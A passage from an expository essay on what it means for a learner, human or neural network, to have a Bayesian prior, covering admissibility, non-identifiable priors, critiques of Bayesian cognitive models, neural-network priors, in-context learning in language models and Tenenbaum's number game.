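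The theorem also applies only to admissible rules, and a real learner may not use one. People often "probability match", giving each answer about as often as it is probable. With equal priors, a matcher answers A 80% of the time after a red ball and 20% of the time after a white one. The matcher's error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 for either bag, so the third rule dominates matching, and matching is not the best rule for any prior. One can still describe the matcher as having Bayesian beliefs and an odd way of choosing answers, but Wald's theorem doesn't support that description.

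A common reply is that the theorem's conclusion should hold approximately for good learners. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on Bayesian models, argues that a neural network that solves an inductive problem well is probably approximating Bayesian inference, since Bayes' rule gives the best solution. This is plausible when the network's performance is close to the best possible on a known range of problems, but less convincing when the network merely outperforms the alternatives. Admissibility is also a low standard, because a learner that always answers A, whatever the colour, satisfies it.

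### Separating assumptions from data

Cognitive scientists usually have a more practical reason for using Bayesian descriptions. In Bayes' rule the data enter only through the likelihood, so the prior represents everything else that favours one hypothesis over another. If researchers can describe two learners facing the same problem by priors over the same hypotheses, they can compare the learners' assumptions directly, even if one learner is a child and the other is a computer program.

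This kind of description belongs to what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level. In 1982 Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. The computational level specifies the problem and what counts as a solution. The algorithmic level specifies the representations and steps that produce an answer, and the implementational level specifies the physical parts that carry out the steps.

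A forecaster with a flat prior over p, a coin's probability of heads, can use any of several algorithms. One counts the heads, h, and the tosses, n, and computes (h + 1)/(n + 2). Another stores a probability for each of a thousand values of p and updates all of them after every toss. A third picks values of p at random, simulates the tosses, discards the values that fail to reproduce the record, and averages the rest. Their forecasts are the same apart from small approximation errors, so at the computational level they are one learner. Working out how long each takes, or how each would fail with too little memory, requires the algorithmic level.

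Many psychologists object that a Bayesian model leaves out the mechanism, which is what psychologists traditionally want to know. The encyclopedia's entry answers that the model provides a target, since any proposed mechanism must reproduce the behaviour that the model describes. Researchers have also tried to link Bayesian models to mechanisms by borrowing algorithms from statistics that approximate Bayesian inference. A person who draws one hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability, and answers accordingly, will probability match. Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2014 that answering from very few draws can be a sensible use of limited time. On this view, the apparent departure from Bayesian reasoning results from approximating it with few draws.

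### Different priors, same behaviour

The division into assumptions and data is informative only if the learner's behaviour determines it, and often it does not. For example, if someone sees one red ball and then judges the two bags equally probable, at least three combinations of prior and likelihood explain the judgement.

| Prior for A | How many times likelier red is under A | A after one red | A after two reds |
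|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 4 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A researcher who assumes that the person believed the label on the bags would choose the first row and report a bias towards B. Another might choose the last row and report that the person had no bias and ignored the ball. In this case, the researchers could easily distinguish the rows by asking the person for a judgement before the first draw or after a second one.

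Choices are harder to interpret than judgements, because they also depend on how bad the learner considers each mistake. Suppose one learner gives A a prior of 0.1 and treats both mistakes as equally bad. Another gives A a prior of 0.5 but treats saying A when the bag is B as nine times as bad as saying B when the bag is A. After one red ball, the first learner has a posterior of 0.31 for A and answers B. The second has a posterior of 0.8 for A but also answers B, because its expected loss is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for answering A and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for answering B. The two learners will agree after any number of draws. Expected loss depends on the product of prior, likelihood and loss for each hypothesis, so dividing a hypothesis's prior by nine and multiplying its loss by nine doesn't change the choice.

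More draws from the bag therefore cannot distinguish these learners, but a researcher can do so by asking each of them, after the red ball, to bet on the colour of the next one. The learner with equal priors gives red a probability of 0.68 and bets on red, while the other gives it 0.38 and bets on white. This works only if neither learner cares about one colour more than the other, an assumption the researcher has to justify separately.

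Sometimes even a complete record of a learner's forecasts doesn't determine its prior. Suppose two learners forecast the flashes of a machine that flashes red or white. One believes that the machine has a fixed chance of red, and has a flat prior over that chance. The other is certain that the machine works like an urn that starts with one red ball and one white. It draws a ball, flashes its colour, and returns it with another ball of the same colour. After h red flashes in n, the urn holds h + 1 red balls out of n + 2, so both learners always forecast red with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). Yet the first spreads its prior over many simple hypotheses, while the second puts all of its prior on one complicated hypothesis. De Finetti's theorem gives a unique prior only because it fixes the form of the likelihood in advance.

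An intervention would distinguish the two learners. Suppose an experimenter presses a button that makes the first flash red, and the machine treats a forced flash like any other. The first learner learns nothing about the machine's fixed chance, so its probability that the next flash will be red stays at 1/2. The second thinks the urn has gained a red ball, so it raises its probability to 2/3.

### The dispute in psychology

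Problems of this kind were central to a long argument about Bayesian models of the mind. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised models that explain behaviour as the best response to a problem without considering mechanisms or measuring actual environments. They compared this approach with behaviourism, which also set aside what happens inside the head. They argued that Bayes' rule itself does little more than count votes for hypotheses, so a model's psychological content lies in its hypotheses and priors. Nick Chater and colleagues replied that the "fundamentalists" were imaginary, because Bayesian modellers cared about representations and mechanisms and had published work on both.

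Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis objected in 2012 that a modeller who can adjust the prior, the likelihood and the loss after seeing the results can make almost any behaviour look optimal. They called many Bayesian explanations "just-so stories" for this reason. They also said researchers seldom compared Bayesian models with simpler alternatives that might fit as well. Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied that critics should distinguish the Bayesian framework from the models built with it. Experiments cannot refute the framework, because it is a language for stating theories, but further data can contradict a model's specific assumptions about the prior.

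In 2013 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued that researchers tended to report the tasks on which people looked close to optimal, and that Bayesian models of similar tasks differed without a principled reason, particularly in how they turned a posterior into an answer. If the posterior for A is 0.8, a model that always picks the more probable answer predicts A every time, while one that matches probabilities predicts A 80% of the time. A modeller who can choose between these rules after seeing the data can fit either result. Noah Goodman and colleagues replied in 2015 that the disputed choices had independent justification and that the critics had relied on an unrepresentative selection of the research.

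The critics seem right that a good fit proves little when the modeller chose the prior to obtain it. The case is much stronger when the prior has independent support. Griffiths and Tenenbaum measured how everyday quantities such as film takings are distributed, and used those distributions to predict people's guesses. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater explained errors in a reasoning task by supposing that people expect most properties to be rare, then ran new experiments to test that supposition. Neither kind of evidence shows that people calculate with Bayes' rule, but each restricts which priors a modeller may use, so the model's predictions can turn out to be wrong.

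### Descriptions that need no beliefs

Statistical learning theorists often describe a learner's assumptions without attributing degrees of belief to it, using the VC dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced around 1970. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that a hypothesis space can label in every possible way. For rectangles on the papaya grid, it is four. Any selection of the four kinds of papaya at the middles of the grid's sides can be covered by a rectangle that leaves out the others. No set of five kinds allows this, because a rectangle that covers the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of them also covers any that remain. The space of all possible rules on the grid has a VC dimension of 25.

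A low VC dimension means that the hypothesis space is restrictive, and it gives the kind of guarantee that Sterkenburg and Grünwald use to justify learning methods relative to a model. The gap between error on the data and error on new cases shrinks roughly in proportion to √(v/n), where v is the VC dimension and n is the number of examples. Unlike a bound based on counting hypotheses, this works for infinite spaces. For example, rectangles whose sides can lie anywhere on a continuous scale have a VC dimension of four. But the VC dimension describes only the hypothesis space. It is the same for a learner that always adopts the smallest rectangle that fits the data and one that always adopts the largest, even though they make opposite predictions about many papayas, a difference that a prior can express.

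Description length comes closer to a prior. Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978 that a learner should choose the hypothesis that allows the shortest complete message about the data, counting both the hypothesis and the details it leaves out. Listing the tastes of all 25 kinds of papaya takes 25 binary digits. Alternatively, one can name a rectangle, which takes about 7.8 digits because there are 225 of them, then give the number of exceptions, which takes 4.7, and identify them. This message is shorter than the list if there are three exceptions, at about 23.7 digits, but longer if there are four, at 26.1.

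A code that spends ℓ binary digits on a hypothesis corresponds to a prior of 2^(−ℓ), so minimising the length of this kind of message is the same as maximising prior times likelihood. But someone can choose a code for efficiency without thinking that hypotheses with shorter codes are more probable. Some later versions of the method do not correspond to any single prior. One gives each sequence of coin tosses a probability proportional to the highest likelihood that any value of p gives it. The probability that the first two tosses are both heads is then 0.400 if the statistician plans two tosses, but 0.397 if the statistician plans three. Because these probabilities depend on when the experiment will stop, they cannot all come from one distribution over endless sequences.

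PAC-Bayes bounds extend the guarantee that Wilson relies on, which covers a learner that settles on one hypothesis, to learners that spread their choice over several. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Let P be a prior that someone fixes before seeing the data. After seeing n independent examples, the learner picks a distribution Q by any method it likes and predicts with a hypothesis drawn at random from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

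average error on new cases ≤ average error on the data + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n),

where both averages weight the hypotheses by Q. The quantity KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the learner has moved from P. Suppose P gives each of the 225 rectangles the same probability. If the learner settles on one rectangle, the divergence is ln 225, or 5.4, and with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the last term is 0.079. If it spreads its choice evenly over nine rectangles, the divergence falls to 3.2 and the last term to 0.072.

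As with Wilson's guarantee, P need not represent anyone's beliefs, and Q need not be the Bayesian posterior. A small value on the right-hand side is therefore a reason to trust the learner's predictions on new cases from the same source, but not evidence that the learner started from P.

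## Whether a neural network has a prior

A neural network is hard to describe in Bayesian terms because its program contains no list of hypotheses and no probabilities for them. Yet it generalises, so it must have an inductive bias. For a language model, a network trained to predict text, the question of whether it has a prior applies to two kinds of learning. Training changes the model's weights, and the trained model can also learn from examples in a prompt while its weights stay fixed.

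### Weights, architecture and gradient descent

A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* describes it as a series of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The architecture is the number of layers, the number of units in each, and the connections between them.

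Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error on the data fastest:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the error,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual version, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

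An architecture can exclude hypotheses, as a convolutional network does by applying the same weights at every position in an image. But many architectures exclude very little. The *Primer* cites a result that even a simple two-layer network can fit any labels once it has more weights than examples. If such a network generalises well, it must favour some of the functions that fit the data over others.

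### Random weights as a prior over functions

A single unit is enough to show where such a preference can come from. Suppose it takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. There are four possible inputs and therefore 16 possible functions. If b, w₁ and w₂ are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the functions have very unequal probabilities. Some of them are:

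| Function | Probability |
|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.277 |
| Always 0 | 0.277 |
| Copy x₁ | 0.048 |
| 1 if either input is 1, or both are | 0.042 |
| 1 only if both inputs are 1 | 0.015 |
| 1 if exactly one input is 1 | 0 |

Now suppose that, in the data, the output is 1 when both inputs are 0 and when only x₁ is 1. One way to learn from these data is to draw random weights and discard every draw that does not fit. About 37.5% of draws fit. Of these, 78% output 1 when only x₂ is 1, and 83% output 1 when both inputs are 1. A learner that gave the 16 functions equal prior probability would assign a probability of 50% to an output of 1 in both cases.

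Researchers call this procedure guess and check. It is Bayesian inference with a prior P(f), the probability that random weights produce the function f. The likelihood is 1 for functions that fit the data and 0 for the rest. The posterior probability of a function that fits is therefore P(f) divided by the total prior probability of all functions that fit.

In the 1990s Radford Neal worked out this prior for a network with one extremely wide hidden layer. With H hidden units, the output is

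f(x) = (1/√H) × Σ vⱼ φ(wⱼ · x),

where φ is the nonlinear function, wⱼ holds the weights into unit j, and vⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output. If the vⱼ are random with mean 0 and variance 1, the output is a sum of many independent random terms. By the central limit theorem, it approaches a Gaussian distribution as H grows. The outputs at any several inputs are jointly Gaussian too, and a distribution over functions with this property is called a Gaussian process. Its kernel gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs, which here is the average of φ(w · x) × φ(w · x′) over random w.

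For example, if each hidden unit outputs +1 or −1 depending on the sign of w · x, and the weights are Gaussian, then the covariance between the outputs for two inputs is 1 − 2θ/π, where θ is the angle between the inputs in radians. If the data fix the output at 1 for one input, the expected output for another input equals this covariance, which is 0.8 if the inputs are 18 degrees apart and 0 if they are at right angles. The prior therefore determines how much each observation influences predictions about similar inputs. Wilson notes that the same reasoning gives kernels for infinitely wide networks with many layers.

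Random weights favour simple functions because many different settings produce them. For instance, if the last unit has a large enough negative b, the network outputs 0 for every input, for almost any setting of its other weights. A complicated function needs many weights to take suitable values. As a rough guide, if a function requires K yes-or-no choices about the weights and leaves everything else free, a random draw produces it with probability 2^(−K). *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes theoretical and experimental evidence that a function's probability falls exponentially as its description gets longer. The resulting prior resembles Solomonoff's, with weights in place of programs.

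### Comparing gradient descent with Bayesian sampling

Networks are trained by gradient descent, so this prior describes trained networks only if gradient descent finds functions similar to those found by guess and check. For a linear model, the match can be exact. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the only example has inputs 1 and 2 and output 5, so the weights must satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The gradient of the squared error always lies along the direction (1, 2), so gradient descent moves the weights along that direction until they fit and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged. If the initial weights are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the final weights have exactly the distribution that Bayes' rule gives when the initial distribution is the prior. Deep networks do not have this simple geometry, so experiments are needed to test how well the prior describes them.

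In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. They used the same 10,000 training images from about a million random starting points, and stopped each run when the network classified every training image correctly. They then recorded the network's labels for 100 new images, and counted two networks as the same function if all these labels agreed. There are 2^100 possible functions under this definition, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and only about one in 10^25 of them makes three or fewer mistakes on the new images.

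Guess and check was not feasible for the Bayesian half of the comparison. As *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) points out, a random function fits n binary labels with probability 1/2^n. Random networks fit structured data more often than that, but still far too rarely for the method to work on 10,000 images. Mingard and his co-authors instead used the Gaussian process for an infinitely wide network, conditioned it on the training images, and drew a million functions from the result.

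The two samples were very similar. A function's frequency in one was typically within a factor of ten of its frequency in the other, and the same few tens of functions made up 90% of both. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. The trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of the new images on average, and the Bayesian draws 1.61%. Agreement was broadly similar for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar measurements, and for several variants of gradient descent.

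Mingard and colleagues explain the match by the sizes of the regions of weights that produce each function. One region can be larger than another by many orders of magnitude, so a path downhill from a random start is much more likely to end in the larger one, whatever route it takes. If so, the match should get worse when the regions differ less in size. To test this, they gave 20% of the training images random labels, which makes every function that fits the data complicated. The average error rose to 5.8% for the Bayesian draws and 13.4% for the trained networks. Functions found by both methods still made up 99.3% of the Bayesian draws, but only 24.3% of the trained networks.

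These results are good evidence that the prior explains most of what a small network learns from clean data, but they are weaker evidence about networks trained on noisy data. The experiments are also limited to comparing functions on at most 100 new images at a time, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of images.

### Changing the prior

If the prior causes good generalisation, weakening its preference for simple functions should make generalisation worse. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), using functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs and 2^128 such functions. The researchers varied the standard deviation of the initial random weights in ten-layer networks. For the kind of unit they used, a standard deviation of 1 gives a strong preference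 for simple functions and 8 gives a weaker one.

Both kinds of network learned 64 of the 128 cases perfectly and then predicted the rest. When the true function was simple, the networks with the weaker preference made many more mistakes. When it was very complicated, both kinds did badly. A learner that chose at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the 64 learned cases did no better than chance, whatever the true function was.

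The paper estimates that even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10^25 times more probable than average. This was not enough, because the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function has a prior proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the prior falls only as 2^(−0.8K), a function of complexity 20 is 2^64 times more probable than one of complexity 100, but there are about 2^80 times as many functions of complexity 100. Together, the functions of complexity 100 are therefore about 2^16, or 65,536, times more probable than those of complexity 20.

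The initial weights are also the starting point for gradient descent, so changing them may affect training as well as the prior. The paper therefore also used Bayes' rule to predict the results of training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all cases fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. With an error of 10%, the chance of fitting 64 examples is about 0.001. The researchers estimated this likelihood for functions at each level of complexity, multiplied it by the prior measured from random networks, and compared the result with a thousand training runs. The prediction captured the main pattern for three target functions and several sizes of training set. This makes it much more plausible that the prior was responsible, rather than a side effect of large initial weights.

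### What the optimiser adds

The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, can have a bias of its own. In the linear example with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, ordinary gradient descent that starts from zero ends at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. If the learning rate is four times as large for w₁ as for w₂, it ends at w₁ = 2.5 and w₂ = 1.25. Both solutions fit the training data, but for a new case with inputs 1 and 0, the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 2.5.

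Mingard and colleagues saw similar effects in their 2020 experiments. When they used the Adam optimiser and raised the batch size from 32 to 512 images, the average error on the digits rose from 1.13% to 2.67%. The architecture and the initial weights were the same, so the prior cannot account for the difference. Multiplying the learning rate by four reduced the error to 2.14%.

Theoretical results are mixed. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses gradient descent with a constant learning rate, which moves towards a minimum of the error and then bounces around near it. With suitable settings, the weights it visits there approximate draws from a Bayesian posterior. But *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified network that multiplies matrices of weights together, and proves that guess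 and check generalises poorly when the network is wide compared with its depth. Gradient descent from small random weights can still generalise in such a network, so the prior from random weights cannot by itself explain generalisation here.

The volume hypothesis holds that solutions which generalise well are common because they take up more of the space of weights. Its supporters agree that the optimiser also matters. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) argues that volume can explain much of generalisation, but accepts that gradient descent has further biases that help. The 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues uses the prior to explain only why large networks generalise at all, not how to make them generalise better. It also suggests that biases from the optimiser probably contributed a good deal to recent language models such as GPT-4.

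### Large networks with soft preferences

In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that large networks can memorise their training data by training image classifiers to fit randomly chosen labels perfectly. The same kind of network generalised well when trained on the correct labels. A measure that depends only on what a network can represent, such as its VC dimension, is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference in generalisation.

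Wilson argues that a soft preference for simpler functions within a large hypothesis space easily explains how a network can fit random labels and still generalise from correct ones. A learner with this preference will find a simple function for correct labels and a complicated one for random labels. He shows that a penalised polynomial of degree 150 behaves this way, as does a Gaussian process trained on the same images as Zhang's networks.

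He also argues that adding weights can strengthen a network's preference for simple functions. More weights allow more functions, but the number of weight settings that give simple solutions may grow even faster than the number that give complicated ones. He cites evidence that larger trained models can be compressed into less memory than smaller ones, and that larger language models generate less complex text. He also cites a study in which trained vision transformers were more consistent than convolutional networks in treating a shifted image the same way as the original, even though only the convolutional architecture is meant to ensure this.

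Wilson concludes that good generalisation doesn't require the biases of stochastic gradient descent, citing experiments where guess and check was competitive with gradient descent. This is probably true for problems small enough for guess and check. The result on matrix factorisation shows that the conclusion doesn't hold for every architecture, and Wilson himself calls it an open question why larger models should prefer simpler functions.

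Sterkenburg points out, in discussing the 2025 experiments, that even a full account of the prior would not justify it. In those experiments, the stronger preference for simple functions helped when the true function was simple, but not when it was very complicated.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

A language model can also learn without any change to its weights. When the prompt contains a few examples, such as pairs of numbers or labelled sentences, the model's next prediction takes them into account. This is called in-context learning. The learner here is the trained network, viewed as a function from prompts to predictions. Its hypotheses are the tasks that the examples could illustrate, and its prior over those tasks need not resemble the prior over functions that random weights give.

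Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference about a hidden concept. The core of the argument is short:

1. Someone generates each training document by choosing a concept c with probability P(c), then writing text according to c.
2. Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the next word. The average reward, measured by the logarithm of that probability, is highest if the model gives each word its true probability in view of the preceding text.
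3. That true probability is Σ P(next word | text, c) × P(c | text), summed over concepts.
4. Therefore, a perfectly trained model predicts as a Bayesian learner would, with the frequencies of concepts in the training data as its prior.

Suppose each document lists draws from one of the two bags described earlier, and 10% of documents use bag A (80% red) while 90% use bag B (20% red). Of 100 documents, about 26 start with a red ball, 8 from A and 18 from B. The second ball is also red in about 6.4 of the 8 and 3.6 of the 18, or 10 in all. A model that has learned these frequencies gives a second red ball a probability of 10/26, or 0.38. The learner with a prior of 0.1 on bag A reached the same answer by Bayes' rule, but the model only needs to imitate its training data.

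Real training doesn't meet these conditions exactly. A model has limited capacity and data, and a prompt that strings together unrelated examples may look unlike anything in its training. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the inference can succeed despite this mismatch between prompt and training data. For real models, the argument gives a reason to expect roughly Bayesian behaviour on familiar kinds of prompt, but it gives no assurance about unfamiliar ones.

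*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) mentions other accounts of in-context learning. Some researchers describe it as a form of gradient descent that the network carries out while it processes the prompt, and others as a form of regression. These accounts need not conflict with the Bayesian one, since they concern the algorithm the network uses. Penalised least squares, for example, can give the same estimates as Bayesian inference with a Gaussian prior. Researchers found in 2022 that examples in a prompt can improve performance even if their labels are random, which is harder to reconcile with the Bayesian account. A Bayesian can reply that such examples still reveal the subject and format of the task, but that reply needs to be checked against the size of the effect.

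### The martingale test

A Bayesian learner with an exchangeable distribution cannot expect its own forecast to drift. Suppose it has a flat prior over a coin's chance of heads and has seen 4 heads in 5 tosses, so it gives heads a probability of 5/7. After one more toss, the forecast will be 6/8 if the coin lands heads and 5/8 if it lands tails. Weighting these by the learner's current probabilities gives

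5/7 × 6/8 + 2/7 × 5/8 = 5/7,

which is the current forecast again. In general, the average of the next forecast must equal the present one. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

A researcher can test whether a language model's forecasts are consistent with a prior by appending each possible outcome to the prompt and checking whether the new forecasts, weighted by the model's probabilities for those outcomes, average to the original forecast. Suppose a model forecasts heads with probability 5/7 (about 0.71), but would forecast 0.9 after heads and 0.6 after tails. Its average next forecast is about 0.81, so no prior over a fixed chance of heads can produce these forecasts.

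Fabian Falck and colleagues applied a martingale test to language models in 2024 and, as Akata and colleagues report, found violations. This is strong evidence against the claim that in-context learning on exchangeable data is exactly Bayesian, but it does not exclude every Bayesian description. For example, a learner that gives the first outcome probability 1/2 and every repeat probability 0.8 also fails the test. After one head, it gives heads probability 0.8 on the next toss, but its average forecast of heads for the toss after that is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This learner is coherent, and its prior gives probability 1 to a process in which outcomes tend to repeat. A language model that fails may similarly be treating a list of tosses as text, where order often matters, in which case the failure comes from a wrong assumption about the kind of data it has received.

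Another test begins by estimating the model's prior. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) described prediction tasks to language models and told them to use a linear rule. They first asked for predictions at 25 random inputs without giving any examples, and calculated the coefficients that best fit the answers. Repeating this with many wordings of the task gave a distribution of coefficients, which they treated as the model's prior. They then repeated the procedure with examples in the prompt to estimate its posterior. They applied Bayes' rule to the estimated prior and checked whether the result matched the estimated posterior.

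On real datasets, the match was inconsistent. The priors estimated this way were also less informative than those the researchers obtained by asking the same models directly for each coefficient's mean and standard deviation. A language model may therefore state one prior and predict according to another. However, the estimate depends on the model following the instruction to be linear, so some of the mismatch may come from answers that no linear rule fits.

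### Which functions a language model expects

Akata and colleagues used Gaussian processes to study language models' inductive biases when predicting unknown functions. They drew 200 functions from each of several kernels, added noise, and showed models up to 49 points from a function before asking them to predict its output at a new input. The main tests used three sizes of Qwen-3, an open model.

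The kernels differed in how smooth their functions are. For the squared exponential kernel, whose functions are smooth, the correlation between the outputs at two inputs a distance δ apart is exp(−δ²/2ℓ), where ℓ is a length scale. For the roughest kernel, Matérn ½, it is exp(−δ/ℓ). With ℓ = 8, moving the input by 0.1 typically changes the output by about 4% of its standard deviation under the squared exponential kernel and about 16% under Matérn ½.

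With more examples, the models' errors generally approached those of a Gaussian process with the right kernel. They were also well below the expected errors of a rule that copies the output of the nearest example. The closeness to the Gaussian process is better evidence of learning. The comparison with copying is weak because copying is expected to do no better than always answering zero. The paper reports a variance of 0.001 for both the functions and the noise, so always answering zero would have an expected squared error of 0.002. Copying would have at least that much expected error even if the nearest example had exactly the same input, because both outputs contain noise.

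The researchers gave the same examples to a language model and to Gaussian processes with different kernels. Each process yields a probability distribution for the next output, and the researchers scored each kernel by how probable the language model's answers were under that distribution. They took the kernel with the highest average score as an approximation to the model's inductive bias. For functions of one input, the roughest kernel scored highest and the smoothest lowest for all three sizes of Qwen-3. For functions of three or four inputs, the smoothest kernel scored highest. Unlike the models on one-input functions, people seem to expect smooth functions.

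The method has a serious flaw, which the researchers found by testing it on learners whose kernel they knew. It attributed predictions to the rough kernel even when a Gaussian process with the smooth kernel had made them. A rough kernel gives a wider distribution for the next output, so it penalises misses less. If an answer is 0.15 away from the centre of both distributions, a standard deviation of 0.2 gives it about 17 times the probability density that a standard deviation of 0.05 does.

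The researchers tried to correct for this by adding the same extra variance to every distribution and estimating its size from the data. With this correction, smoother kernels scored higher in some cases, but short length scales still scored better than long ones within the squared exponential family. The study gives fairly good evidence that these models favor functions whose outputs change over short distances, but little evidence that they favor jagged curves. The models here and in *AutoElicit* are also much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may favor different functions.

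### What "has a prior" can mean

Some networks compute with a prior. In a Bayesian neural network, the subject of the *Primer*, researchers choose a prior over the weights and a program approximates the posterior. Ordinary training keeps only one setting of the weights and no probabilities for the alternatives. A language model might represent probabilities for several tasks in its internal activity, but researchers would have to examine its internal workings to establish this, because different algorithms can give the same predictions.

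A learner can also behave exactly as if it had a prior, whatever it computes internally. The linear model trained from Gaussian weights does so, and so would a perfectly trained language model in Xie's argument. The claim that a learner behaves this way is easy to refute once someone specifies the hypotheses. For example, a single real violation of the martingale property rules out every prior over fixed chances. If no one specifies the hypotheses, the claim is nearly empty, because any coherent forecaster has a distribution over sequences.

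Most of the evidence about neural networks supports only the weaker claim that a prior is a useful approximation. Such a claim should specify the range of data it covers and how accurate the approximation is. For networks that classify clean images of digits, the prior from random weights predicts how often training produces each of the common functions, usually to within a factor of ten. When a fifth of the labels are randomised, the prediction is poor, even though the architecture and the distribution of initial weights are the same. A researcher who tested the approximation only on clean images would miss this failure.

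## The number game: inferring a prior from people's and models' answers

People cannot report the probabilities in their priors, and a trained network contains no list of them, so researchers usually infer a prior from a learner's answers. Psychologists often use the number game for this. The game is simple enough that researchers can write out a complete Bayesian model of it, and they have given it to both people and language models.

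### The task

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum asked people to imagine a short computer program that accepts only some of the numbers from 1 to 100, such as odd numbers or numbers between 30 and 45. Participants saw one or more randomly chosen numbers that the program accepted, then rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 other numbers.

After seeing only 16, the eight participants gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, but rated 8 a little above 9, and 17 above 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two close to 1 and everything else close to 0. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, their ratings fell gradually with distance from the examples, and dropped below 0.5 two or three numbers outside their range.

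Many psychologists explained such results with two mental processes, one that applies rules and one that compares new cases with remembered examples. Tenenbaum argued that a single Bayesian model accounts for both patterns.

### The Bayesian model

Each hypothesis in the model is a set of numbers that the program might accept. Of the 5,083 hypotheses, 5,050 are intervals, such as "16 to 23", and 33 are mathematical rules. The rules include odd, even, square, cube and prime numbers, multiples and powers of small numbers, and numbers that end in a particular digit. Tenenbaum chose these two kinds because earlier analyses of people's similarity judgments of the digits 0 to 9 had produced groups of both kinds, such as {2, 4, 8} and {1, 2, 3, 4}, so the hypothesis space has some support from outside the number game.

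The prior gives a total probability of λ to the mathematical rules, which share it equally. The intervals share the remaining 1 − λ in proportion to

|h| × exp(−|h|/σ),

where |h| is the size of the hypothesis, meaning how many numbers it contains. This favours intervals of about σ numbers over very short or very long ones. Tenenbaum used λ = 1/2 and σ = 10. Although λ = 1/2 treats the two groups equally, it strongly favours individual rules. With 33 rules sharing one half and 5,050 intervals sharing the other, a rule is about 150 times as probable as an average interval.

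For the likelihood, the model assumes that each example is a random draw from the numbers the program accepts. The probability of n examples is therefore

P(examples | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ if h contains all of them, and 0 otherwise.

To predict whether the program accepts a new number y, the model adds up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain y. This sum is the posterior predictive probability, because the program accepts y with probability 1 under the hypotheses that contain y and 0 under the rest.

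### The size principle

The likelihood favours small hypotheses, more strongly with each example. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64, and 50 even numbers from 2 to 100. The program therefore produces 16 with probability 1/6 if it accepts powers of two, and with probability 1/50 if it accepts even numbers. The likelihood ratio is 50/6, or about 8. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, it is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800. If the program accepted every even number, it would be a remarkable coincidence that all four examples were powers of two.

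Suppose a learner considers only four rules and thinks them equally probable at the start.

| Rule | Size | Posterior after 16 | Posterior after 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | 6 | 0.51 | 0.9998 |
| Squares | 10 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Multiples of four | 25 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.06 | 0.0002 |

After seeing only 16, this learner gives a probability of 0.69 that the program accepts 32, 0.49 that it accepts 36 and 0.06 that it accepts 10. After all four examples, it is almost certain that the program accepts 32 and rejects 10. Its predictions change from graded to all-or-none, although it uses the same calculation both times.

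When the examples are 16, 23, 19 and 20, none of the mathematical rules fits, but many intervals of similar size do. The smallest, 16 to 23, contains eight numbers, and 15 to 24 contains ten. The likelihood ratio between them is only (10/8)⁴, or 2.4, so the posterior is spread over many intervals. With Tenenbaum's settings, the model gives 24 a probability of about 0.72, 25 about 0.53 and 26 about 0.39. The probability drops below one half at about the same distance as people's ratings did.

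The size principle cannot replace the prior. The rule "powers of two except 4 and 32" also fits 16, 8, 2 and 64. It contains only four numbers, while "powers of two" contains six, so its likelihood is (6/4)⁴ times as high, or about five times. The model ignores this rule only because Tenenbaum left it out of the hypothesis space. People evidently find it implausible too, though nothing in the four examples counts against it.

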